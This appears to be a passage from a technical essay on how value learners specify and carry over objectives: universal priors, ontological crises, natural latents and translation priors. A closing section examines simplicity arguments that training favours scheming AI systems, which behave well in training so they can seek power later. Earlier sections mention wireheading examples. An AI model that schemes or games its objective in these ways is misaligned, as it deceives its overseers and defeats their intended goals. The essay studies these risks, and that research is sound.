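where the sum runs over the possible values of z. An objective on percept histories can therefore stand in for one on hidden states. If the hospital system detaches all the sensors, the history includes that action, which lowers the probability that patients with normal readings are well and so lowers the score. A function of the readings alone couldn't do this. But a program for U has to include a model of the world. If that model is wrong about how records relate to patients, U is wrong as well, and the agent may go on pursuing U after its other beliefs have improved.

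If the agent learns the model, the model's variables don't exist yet when the designer writes the objective. The designer can only write specifications, such as a person's name, description and photograph, which the agent later tries to match to something in its model. Hibbard thinks this can work in the physical world, which designers know a fair amount about, but is impossible if they know nothing about the environment. A specification may match several things, or it may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking.

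The choice of reference machine can determine which objectives are available to the learner, not only their odds. Hibbard's agent chooses the model q with the highest value of P(h | q) · 2^−|q|, where |q| is the length of the model's program. Suppose two models predict the readings equally well, but one has a variable for each patient's health and the other calculates future readings directly from past ones. If the second is shorter on the chosen machine, the agent prefers it, and there is no variable for "patients recover" to match.

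### Descriptions of the whole world

A designer worried about leaving something out could let objectives score complete physical descriptions of the universe. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes this view in order to argue against it. The domain then includes every physical difference between a healthy patient and a sick one. But the objective's program has to find the patients among the particles, and if people care about beauty or consciousness, it has to detect those too. The outcome space no longer rules out such objectives, but they need extra code, and how much depends on the reference machine.

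Even a complete physical description of the universe doesn't specify where the agent is, which matters if two identical hospitals exist and the agent should look after its own. The description also leaves out any moral facts that don't follow from the physical ones, though a value learner can still represent some moral uncertainty by dividing its belief between objectives that score the same world differently. Finally, the description must use some list of basic physical ingredients, and if physicists revise that list, the designer has the separate problem of translating the objective into the new terms.

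### Objectives that no program can compute

Some objectives can't be learned even with unlimited detail about the outcome, because a program has to return a score, to any required precision, after reading only a finite part of the description. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* gives the example of a button that is worth 10 if someone ever presses it and −10 if nobody does. After a million days without a press, either score is still possible, and if nobody ever presses it, a program that looks for a press will never stop searching. The complete description determines the score, but no program can compute it in every case, so a universal prior gives this objective zero weight on any machine.

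"The disease never comes back" has the same structure if the future is endless. A designer could approximate it with a score of 1 − 2^−t if the disease returns in year t and 1 if it never does. Ten years of records determine the score to within 0.001. But a return in year 20 counts as almost as good as no return, which the patient may not accept.

Another solution is to give up complete outcomes. In a framework due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, values belong to events, such as "someone presses the button this week", and there need not be any most detailed events. The value of an event E has to be the weighted average of the ways in which it could happen:

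V(E) = P(A | E) · V(E and A) + P(not A | E) · V(E and not A).

The agent then doesn't have to find out whether anyone will ever press the button. If it thinks the probability is 90%, the value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and it can revise this figure every day.

However, the probability may be impossible to compute. Suppose someone chooses a program at random and presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The probability for each day is computable, but the probability that they ever press it is the probability that a random program halts, which is a standard example of an uncomputable number.

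Some of these objectives also have no optimal policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent receives 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never does. Pressing one step later always earns more. A hospital could probably do without such objectives, since its plans cover limited periods. But the universal prior excludes some goals that anyone can understand and state in a sentence.

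### Whether the agent is part of the outcome

Percept histories also assume a clean boundary between the agent and the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and whom the game can't rewrite. A real hospital system runs on a computer in the building, so its history ends if the power fails. The patients may then survive on backup power or die, but the system's history is the same in both cases, so no objective on histories can score the two outcomes differently.

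The simplest way to put the agent inside its world is to use one universal distribution to predict both its actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail even in an easy environment that returns each action as the next percept. For some sequence of actions, the combined probability that the joint predictor gives to the correct percepts falls to zero, while AIXI's usual mixture keeps it above a fixed positive number. This is a worst case, because an adversary chooses the actions, and an agent that used the joint predictor might never act that way. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to sum to 1 also lets it learn any deterministic environment.

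Other designs go further. Reflective AIXI can consider environments that are as hard to compute as the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it, although it still assumes unlimited computing power. In the most extreme design, by Orseau and Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits in the universe's computation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

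The difficulty seems smaller for objectives than for beliefs. If outcomes are world states, they can include the agent's own hardware, and an objective can rank a power cut in which the patients survive above one in which they die. The agent still has to predict the consequences of its own failure, but the objective doesn't depend on how it makes that prediction.

### How the division of outcomes shifts the prior

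The way an outcome space divides up outcomes can influence the prior even when the space contains every distinction that matters. Suppose a learner considers three outcomes, "recovered", "ill" and "dead", and thinks each is equally likely to be the best, so "recovered" gets a probability of 1/3. If someone splits "ill" into four kinds of illness, there are six outcomes, and the same rule gives "recovered" a probability of 1/6. The probability that some form of illness is best has doubled to 2/3, although nobody has learned anything about what patients want.

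Hutter describes the same effect with ravens. A uniform prior over the proportion of black ravens gives an expected proportion of a half. If ravens are instead recorded as black, white or coloured, a uniform prior over the mixtures lowers this to a third. Only one prior in the usual family treats all colours alike however they are grouped, and after a single black raven it gives probability 1 to the next being black. Rathmanner and Hutter cite a proof that no acceptable prior density solves the problem for all groupings.

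*MDPs are not subjective* considers a similar objection to theorems about what most objectives favour: if one end state were really a million states that look alike to us, most objectives would favour heading for it. It replies that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics determine the states, so an observer isn't free to multiply them. This seems right for an existing agent. But the designer of a value learner is still choosing the implementation, and that choice helps determine the number of states.

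A code-length prior is much less sensitive to such splits. Suppose "recovered", "ill" and "dead" each take 10 bits to describe. Specifying one of four kinds of illness takes two more bits, so each kind gets a quarter of the weight that "ill" had, and together they have the same weight as before. Hutter proves a general version. If a simple program f sorts detailed items x into groups y, then

Σ 2^−K(x) = 2^−K(y), up to a constant factor,

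where the sum runs over all x in the group y. The sum can't be much smaller than 2^−K(y), because a program that has y can search for an item that belongs to it, and so describe that item in few extra bits. The sum can't be much larger either, because 2^−K is, up to a constant factor, the largest weighting that a program can approximate from below and whose total is at most 1.

The difference grows with the number of splits. If someone divides "ill" into a million kinds, a uniform prior gives "recovered" a probability of one in 1,000,002. A code-length prior reduces the weight of "recovered" by at most a constant factor if a simple program can generate the kinds and group them again.

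The same applies to whole objectives. If every outcome scores 0 or 1, there are 8 possible objectives on the three outcomes and 64 on the six. Only 8 of the 64 give all four kinds of illness the same score, so a uniform prior assigns probability 7/8 to the claim that the kind of illness matters, just because the kinds are listed separately. Under a code-length prior, the 8 original objectives keep at least a fixed fraction of their weight, because a short addition to each program is enough to make it ignore the kind.

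But weights can still differ widely within the constant factor. A machine made for a specialist clinic might have a 10-bit name for each of the four illnesses, which would give illness four times the weight of recovery, as under the uniform prior. The constant also depends on the length of the program that sorts the outcomes. Sorting patients into "recovered" and "ill" from a full physical description would take something like a program for medical diagnosis. If that program were 10,000 bits long, the guarantee would allow weights to change by a factor of about 2^10,000.

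## How an objective can be carried over to a new model of the world

As a learner improves its model of the world, it may drop the terms that its designer used to write the objective, so an outcome space that suits it today may not suit it later. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for cases where an agent adopts a better model in which its objective no longer has a clear meaning.

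Suppose, as de Blanc does, that an agent has learned classical physics and must keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the objective is defined in terms of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, which may not contain atoms as separate objects. Its predictions improve, but it can't compare plans until something connects the new model's states to the old objective.

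People seem to have similar crises, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as finding that the things we value are missing from our better models. For example, someone who learns that the world consists of atoms may wonder whether love or free will is real.

In an ontological crisis, unlike a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, nobody has yet written the conversion from the old model to the new one, and people may disagree about which conversion is right. A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the objective on percept histories, since an agent's percepts stay the same when its model changes. But such objectives allow wireheading, and de Blanc finds them unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world.

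### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

Arbital's article *Ontology identification problem* studies the difficulty of carrying an objective over to a new model of the world, using the example of an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond has an unusually precise definition, as carbon in which each atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent still pursues the wrong thing, the complexity of human values can't be the cause.

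The designer may not know what diamond ultimately is. Diamond's carbon atoms each have six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of something else. Arbital calls this an unknown substrate. Even a designer who knows exactly what diamond is may not know which part of the agent's model represents it. This is an unknown representation.

AIXI illustrates why an objective can be hard to specify when the agent's representation of the world is unknown. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict percepts, and only the programs' outputs have a meaning fixed in advance. One of these programs might contain a perfect atom-by-atom simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for extracting the number of diamonds from it. If the designer instead defined the objective as seeing diamonds, the agent could satisfy it by holding pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

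Suppose the designer allows only hypotheses about universes of classical atoms, all in one known format. A short program can then count the diamonds in any universe the agent considers. But the real world is quantum-mechanical, so none of these hypotheses describes it directly. After enough quantum experiments, the simplest remaining hypothesis would describe a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer.

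The agent's predictions would be excellent throughout. As Arbital points out, the agent behaves exactly as if it believed in quarks but gave every universe made of quarks the same score. A constant score adds the same amount to the value of every action, so those universes do not affect what the agent does.

An agent that finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds has the same problem as one that adopts a new theory of physics, and it would probably find such a representation long before it revised any physics. A realistic agent would also use several models at once, such as a model of wings for aerodynamics and a model of atoms for chemistry. *Embedded Agency* notes that models at different levels don't match perfectly and may seriously contradict each other.

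One proposal in the Arbital article is a "transparent prior", which allows only hypotheses in a language that designers know how to search. For example, the arrows between variables in a dynamic Bayesian network show what causes what, so a program could look for the cause of the pictures of diamonds. It could also look for things that fit a description, such as having bonds to four things of the same kind, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. Hibbard's specifications work in a similar way.

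But the simplest network that predicts well might simulate another program that does the actual modelling, which would hide the diamonds again. A powerful agent might also conclude that its pictures come from a simulation, so that their cause is a computer. Choosing a transparent language is a way of choosing a reference machine, because simplicity in that language determines whether the selected model has a category for diamond.

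### Matching two models by what they predict

De Blanc proposes a way to translate an objective without knowing what any state in either model means. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state then determines the probability of each observation. A model with n states therefore consists of an n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and an output matrix A. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both use the same actions and observations.

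The translation is a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. Given φ, the agent can score a new state s by the average

U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U₀(o),

where U₀ is the old objective and the sum runs over all old states o. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical except for those names, φ should pair up their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so.

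To find φ, the method also searches for a second map in the opposite direction, written φ⁻¹ although it needn't be a true inverse. With both maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, we translate the current state into the old model, apply the old model's transition and translate the result back. The maps are good if this prediction is close to the new model's own, if the same holds in the other direction, and if the two models predict similar observations in corresponding states.

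Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · log(p(i)/q(i)),

which is zero if the distributions p and q are the same and grows as q gives less probability to what p expects. For two matrices, D adds up the divergences of their columns. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

with both sums running over the actions. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each of the terms with A, but the matrix sizes then don't match. This version follows the paper's description in words.)

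De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its objective is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple hill-climbing program, which makes small changes to the maps and keeps those that improve the total, ran ten times from random starting points. It found several local optima, where no small change helps, and the best of them gave these matches. The last column applies the same map to a different goal:

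| New cell | Matching old cells | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

So the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been old cell 2, the new middle cell would be worth about half as much as new cell 2, which seems a sensible compromise.

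De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but the middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time and otherwise almost always as one of its neighbours. The maps can't be perfect, because the old corridor is too short. If the agent steps right from new cell 2, it arrives in new cell 3, but the prediction that goes through the old model gives cell 3 a probability of only 28% and cell 4 about 72%.

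The example is also easy because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. Only the right end produces the "right end" observation, so the observation terms are enough to match old cell 4 with new cell 5. "Patients recover" might not have this advantage. If "well" and "ill with a loose sensor" both always produced normal readings, and neither state ever changed, swapping the two in the new model would leave every term of the formula the same, so the method could translate the well patients as ill. Real patients with an untreated illness usually get worse, which would help the method tell the two states apart, but only to the extent that the models predict this decline.

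De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also doesn't cover new sensors, time steps of different lengths or continuous quantities. The designer might list many possible models and translate the objective into each of them before switching the agent on, but the list would have to include the model that the agent eventually adopts.

### Natural latents

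A designer may not need to match whole models if some concepts are bound to appear in any good one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this is true. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is part of a model but is not observed directly, such as a temperature or an infection. Alice wants to be sure she could work out the value of her latent variable from Bob's, whichever one he uses.

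A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so learning one tells us nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. We can estimate it accurately from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about the state of a distant one.

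Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent meets the mediation condition, then Bob's determines Alice's. The idea is that everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's latent. Alice's latent can be read off either of them, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must contain it. If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent A once we know Bob's latent B is at most

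H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

Here ε_med is the dependence between X₁ and X₂ that remains once B is known, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about A that remains after observing only X₁ or only X₂.

Suppose half the patients in a ward have an infection. Two blood tests each give the wrong answer 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. Alice's model has a variable for infection. One test result leaves about 0.081 bits of uncertainty about that variable, down from 1 bit before any tests. If a latent variable in Bob's model fully explains why the tests tend to agree, it leaves at most 2 × 0.081 ≈ 0.16 bits of uncertainty about infection. Someone who used Bob's variable to guess whether a patient was infected would be wrong at most about 8% of the time, even if Bob had no word for infection.

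Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats the process. If all biases are equally likely at the start, knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same result.

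If Alice's latent A is a function g of Bob's latent B, an objective u(A) becomes u(g(B)) in Bob's model. De Blanc uses the same kind of composition. The agent with the thermostat can therefore probably keep its objective when it adopts quantum mechanics, because a quantum model that explains why separate chunks of gas agree must contain the temperature in some form. However, the theorem doesn't provide a way to find g. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which of their words refer to which latents.

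### When the new model makes different predictions

The theorem assumes that both agents give X₁ and X₂ exactly the same probabilities. But an agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts something better than the old one did. In the corridor, the old model predicts that an agent that takes three steps from the left end will see the right end, and the new model predicts that it won't. The guarantee therefore covers only the parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly. Those parts may include a great deal, since a new theory of physics makes almost the same predictions about thermometers as the old one, but they exclude whatever led the agent to change models.

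*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that nearly equal predictions are not enough either. In its example, someone sends a million random bits down a line. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the line is broken and produces unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2^−50.

Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he sees nothing for a latent to explain. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet Alice's contains a million bits more than Bob's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, so about 50 bits of evidence could bring Alice to Bob's view.

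The post's partial remedy is to build the latent by drawing a fresh value for each observable given the others. The two agents' latents then match to within a bound that loosens as the number of observables grows. A commenter questions whether there is anything to fix, since a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a whole subject. That seems right for beliefs, but it is less reassuring for an objective, which has to keep its meaning through such a change.

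### Whether values depend on such concepts

According to *The Pointers Problem*, human values are functions of the latent variables in people's own models. In its example, an AI system shows someone pictures from two possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide in an obscure country. The person may not notice the genocide and may rank the worlds alike, although they would much prefer the one without it. They therefore value a fact about the world that the pictures don't determine.

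Whether such a fact is redundant depends on which observables we choose. A genocide leaves graves, witnesses and missing people, and any of these might reveal it. A model that explained why these traces occur together would probably have to represent the genocide somehow. Other things people care about, such as whether a dying patient who couldn't speak was in pain, leave hardly any traces.

The guarantee doesn't help with values of the second kind. Suppose that 5% of patients with normal readings are ill and have a loose sensor, and that a quick look by a nurse reveals nothing more. The initial uncertainty about whether such a patient is ill is about 0.29 bits, and neither the reading nor the nurse reduces it. The theorem then allows up to 0.57 bits of uncertainty to remain given Bob's latent, which is more than the initial amount. A better blood test and a later examination could make the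 illness redundant, but someone would have to think of adding them.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Alice's latent meets the mediation condition but not the redundancy condition, Bob could use a model that does not determine it. He could use X₁ as his only latent, because X₁ always mediates between itself and X₂. This resembles the model that predicts monitor readings directly from earlier readings and has no variable for anyone's health. The converse shows only that Alice can't rule out such a model, not that Bob will choose it.

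Even a concept that carries over well may leave open how to classify cases that the old model didn't distinguish. Once the diamond maximizer learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees. If "person" is a basic category, a chimpanzee isn't a typical member. But once we describe minds by their parts, chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy but have no recursive language, and we must decide which parts matter. Whoever rewrites the objective in the new terms is therefore answering a moral question, even if they regard the task as technical.

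### Evidence that different minds share concepts

Wentworth and Lorell think that minds in the same world largely converge on the same concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could mean before they heard it. Researchers have found interpretable structures inside neural networks, and they can often merge parts of different networks successfully. Huh and colleagues (2024) suggest that different modern networks represent things in much the same way.

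This makes it more likely that a learner's new model will contain something close to health or diamond. But the evidence mostly covers familiar cases. Two networks could agree about every ordinary patient but disagree about one on a ventilator, and an objective may depend on such patients.

There is also some theory about why networks might converge. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof for a simplified type of network, the embedded deep linear network. If two such networks with different widths and depths are trained on different data by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of making many small corrections, every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, apart from a rotation. A translator would still have to find that rotation, which in general takes about as many matched examples as the representation has dimensions.

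Ziyin and Chuang call it extraordinary that training finds these matching solutions, because most solutions that minimise the error equally well do not match. In their model, then, two networks can fit the data without sharing a representation, and the match comes from the training method. Their proof also suggests at least six ways the match can break down. A learner that chose its model by code length would have a different bias, so the result gives no direct reason to expect such a learner to find the same representation.

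### Putting a prior on translations

A designer who can't tell which translation is right might let the learner be uncertain about it. Each computable translation φ, which here maps each new outcome to a single old one, would get a weight of about 2^−K(φ). The learner would then use these weights to average the old objective's scores under all the translations. This seems in the spirit of a universal prior, since it includes every computable translation.

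However, the prior over translations also leaves out almost no objective. Suppose the old objective gives 1 to some outcomes and 0 to the rest, and let v be any computable objective on the new outcomes that does the same. We can translate each new outcome with v = 1 into some fixed old outcome that scores 1, and every other new outcome into one that scores 0. This translation turns the old objective into v. The program for the translation is only a constant number of bits longer than the program for v, so the prior over translations gives v at least a fixed fraction of the weight it would have had under a universal prior over objectives.

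In the hospital, this means that "monitors read normal" is a possible translation of "patients recover". It maps every patient with a normal reading to a recovered patient in the old model. Suppose the new model has variables for readings and blood chemistry but none for health. If the program for "monitors read normal" takes 100 bits and pointing to the two old outcomes takes another 20, the translation takes 120 bits.

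A good translation has the advantage that it doesn't have to restate the old objective. If it took only 40 bits to get from blood chemistry to health, it would start with 2^80 times the weight of a bad translation that took 120 bits. But if it needed a diagnostic program of 10,000 bits, the bad translation would be ahead by a factor of 2^9,880. A reference machine with a good medical library could shorten that program enough to put the good translation ahead again. The choice of machine therefore matters at least as much here as it did for the original objective.

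The learner could also require translations to predict well, as de Blanc's method does. The old model presumably implies that recovered patients rarely die within a week. Patients with loose sensors die more often, so a translation that classes them as recovered will make worse predictions. If the bad translation lost an average of one bit on each of these patients, about 9,900 of them would cancel its lead. This seems the most useful addition to a prior over translations, because it uses the old model's information about illness as well as its score for illness.

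But good prediction doesn't always give the answer a person would want. It would probably favour counting carbon-14 as carbon, because carbon-14 bonds like other carbon, though a designer who wanted the diamonds for jewellery might object to radioactive ones. If the old model's predictions don't decide, code length does. On a machine that describes atoms by their parts, "six protons" might take 30 bits and "six protons and six neutrons" 36, which gives odds of 64 to 1 in favour of counting carbon-14. On a machine with a separate name for every isotope, "carbon-12" might take 12 bits and the list of all carbon isotopes 25, which gives odds of 8,192 to 1 against counting it.

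Arbital recommends asking the programmers about such ambiguities instead of averaging over them, especially when the possible matches call for different plans. But the agent must then be able to find the programmers in its new model. If it knows them only as things made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has the same problem. The article suggests that the agent might recognise them by their role as the cause of its own code.

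### Learning the objective again

A commenter on the Arbital page questions whether anything needs translating, arguing that no serious proposal would write an objective directly in the terms of one model. A system that has learned from its perceptions what "programmer" means can use the same method to learn it again under a new theory, and its beliefs about what the word refers to will probably adjust as its physics changes. The commenter reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently raised the same objection.

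A value learner could keep the evidence and discard the old objective. When the model changes, the learner defines a new class of objectives over the new outcomes and applies Bayes' rule to all the stored ratings. It doesn't need a map between the old states and the new ones, because the new model has to explain what the raters saw anyway. This is arguably the best option, because mistakes in the old objective aren't carried over and the learner may be able to use distinctions that the old model missed.

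Using ratings to carry over an objective works only to the extent that the ratings cover it. An objective that the designer wrote by hand may come with no ratings at all. Even with plenty of ratings, a learner must explain how they depend on outcomes described in terms the raters never used. If nobody knew about isotopes when the raters compared diamonds, the learner can't tell from their answers whether carbon-14 should count, so it will have to ask them or rely on the code lengths of its reference machine.

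## What simplicity arguments show about the goals of trained AI systems

The designer of a value learner chooses its prior, but most AI systems today are neural networks, and nobody writes down a prior over the goals they might acquire. Developers adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network does well on its training tasks. Many goals could lead to the same good performance, so some people try to predict which one a network will acquire by using a simplicity prior, on the assumption that training favours simple goals.

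### An argument about scheming

Joe Carlsmith, in the report *Scheming AIs*, examines an argument of this kind, drawing on the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A schemer is a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Among networks that do well in training, the training process favours those with simpler algorithms.
2. These networks have much the same model of the world and the same way of planning, so only their goals make some of them simpler than others.
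3. Almost any long-term goal gives a system that understands its situation a reason to do well in training, so that it can pursue the goal later.
4. A system that does well without scheming needs one of a few specific goals, such as the one its developers intended.
5. The simplest goal that leads to scheming is therefore probably simpler than any goal that doesn't.
6. Training therefore favours schemers.

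The claim about training and the comparison of goals both use the word "simpler", and both need the same measure of simplicity, whether that is a reference machine or something else. If training favours algorithms that take few parameters, it doesn't matter which goals have short names in English. A wider choice of goals makes it more likely that one of them is very simple, but until someone specifies the measure, the argument is compatible with almost any probability of scheming.

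Schemers probably also differ from non-schemers in more than their goals. A schemer has to work out when to play along and when to stop, and Carlsmith suggests that this reasoning may take extra parameters. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) adds that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning are hard to implement. This is less of an obstacle for systems that write out their reasoning before they answer.

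### Rewriting a network or counting its parameters

Hubinger measures the simplicity of a network's algorithm by how long the code would be if someone rewrote it in a language such as Python, which serves as the reference machine. Carlsmith calls this re-writing simplicity.

Carlsmith puts more weight on parameter simplicity, which is roughly how few parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. This measure doesn't require choosing a language. It also suggests why training might favour simplicity, since an algorithm that takes fewer parameters leaves more free for other tasks, which should improve performance. Re-writing simplicity would matter only to the extent that it correlates with parameter simplicity.

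People also sometimes call a hypothesis simple just because it is probable. If any of a thousand people in a town could be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" may seem simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but only because it covers more suspects. In this sense, training favours simple goals by definition. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, one can read any prior as a simplicity bias by giving each item a code of log₂(1/probability) bits, rounded up. A goal that training produces once in a thousand runs has a ten-bit code, whatever the goal is. Belrose and Pope make the same objection to simplicity arguments for scheming.

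Carlsmith has a similar worry about a theorem called the Levin bound. If we set a network's parameters at random, the probability that it computes a function f is at most

2^(−K(f) + c),

where c is the same for every f. The reason is that anyone who knows the architecture and the random process can give likely functions short codes, so every likely function has a short description. The constant c has to cover the description of the architecture and the random process. If that takes 10,000 bits, the bound is no constraint on functions with code lengths below 10,000 bits, and so it doesn't determine the odds between two goals of 100 and 120 bits. It also holds for any computable way of setting the parameters, which is why Carlsmith suspects that it is nearly empty.

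Simplicity might still be an objective property that all these measures track imperfectly. Carlsmith calls this view "simplicity realism" and doesn't assume it, though different measures do often seem to agree. Some readers reply that the choice of language matters only a little, because universal languages can all simulate each other, and that people should agree on one with low overhead. But even a small overhead can greatly change the odds between two goals, and training may have a different bias from the language people agree on.

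### The network as a reference machine

Developers usually start training from random parameters. The architecture determines which function each setting of the parameters computes, so every function f has some probability P(f) before training begins, and log₂(1/P(f)) is analogous to its code length. The parameters are like the bits of a program, and the architecture is like the machine that runs it.

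Suppose a network has 100 parameters, each either on or off. If one goal depends on 20 of them and the other 80 make no difference, then 2^80 of the 2^100 settings produce that goal, so a random setting produces it with probability 2^−20. A goal that depends on 30 parameters has a probability of 2^−30, about a thousand times lower. Simple goals are more probable because they leave more parameters free to vary, even without an added preference for simplicity. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real networks, where the probabilities of functions vary by orders of magnitude and fall roughly exponentially as the functions get more complex.

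This helps to answer an objection from Belrose and Pope. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Such networks generalise, even though almost every function that fits the examples gets most other sums wrong. If we counted functions, we would wrongly expect the network to fail. Defenders of simplicity arguments reply that we should count parameter settings instead, since a simple function such as addition has far more of them than a function that is right on those 992 examples and arbitrary elsewhere.

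Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the parameters in many small steps that reduce the error. The size of the steps, the order of the examples and any penalty on large parameters can affect the result. The whole training setup, including the optimiser, is therefore the closest thing to a reference machine.

The comparison fails in two ways. A network of fixed size can't run an interpreter for every other machine, so there may be no compiler constant between two architectures. Some functions also have a probability of zero. Newer models come closer to universality because they can compute for many steps. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) connects the parameters of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to programs for prefix-free Turing machines. But the paper uses this connection to construct new training objectives, which doesn't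 show that ordinary training has the same bias.

Training also isn't a random draw from the functions that fit the data. Such a draw wouldn't depend on where training started, but *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* (2026) finds that a deep network can fit its training data completely without forgetting its initial parameters. Carlsmith gives an example of what a strong simplicity prior would predict if the starting point and the path didn't matter. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up with that goal, even though hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith doubts this and thinks a goal closer to the training tasks, such as getting gold things, is more plausible.

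### Goals made from concepts the network already has

A complicated goal may require few extra parameters if the network already has the concepts for it. Carlsmith roughly estimates that if a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, if only to seem honest, so leaving it out of the goal doesn't save those parameters. The relevant quantity is the number of extra parameters needed to make an existing concept into the goal.

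Specifying a goal might take about as many bits as the address of a concept in the model. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit address can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a goal with an average address would take at most 50 more parameters than the simplest goal, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concludes that the simplicity advantage of schemers may be very small.

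Whether 50 bits is small depends on how training selects goals. If simple goals do better only because they free up parameters, saving 50 out of a trillion can hardly matter. If every extra bit halves a goal's probability, as under a universal prior, a goal that is 50 bits simpler is favored by about 10^15 to one. Neither the argument for scheming nor a count of parameters shows which is closer to the truth.

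How simply a network can represent a goal also depends on its training data. A network pretrained on nurses' notes probably has a concept of recovery, so it can represent the goal "patients recover" by pointing to that concept. A network trained only on monitor readings would have to construct the concept first, so "monitors read normal" would probably be the simpler goal. The simplicity ranking of the same goals can therefore differ between two networks with the same architecture. Goals that come up often in training may be especially simple to represent, but Carlsmith notes that this helps the intended goal at least as much as it helps schemers' goals.

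### What a good approximation guarantees

Some networks might approximate a universal prior because of the data they are trained on. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed training networks on the outputs of random programs. The machine that runs those programs is then the reference machine. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study how much of the ideal predictor's guarantee still holds if a network only approximates that predictor. They measure the gap by η, the number of bits by which the network's average loss over whole sequences exceeds the ideal predictor's.

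If we draw the data-generating process from the prior used in training, the network's total squared error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most 0.69 × η on average. For a single process with prior weight w, however, the excess can be on the order of η/w.

Their proof uses situations that are rare in training. Suppose η is 0.01 bits and a certain history has a one-in-a-million chance under the training distribution. A network could predict perfectly everywhere else but guess 50/50 on each of the next 10,000 symbols after that history. This adds at most 10,000 bits of loss one time in a million, or 0.01 bits on average. Yet in a process that always produces this history, the same guesses add 5,000 to the total squared error. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence of how a network predicts in rare situations, and these may be the only ones in which two goals that agree in training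 lead to different behaviour.

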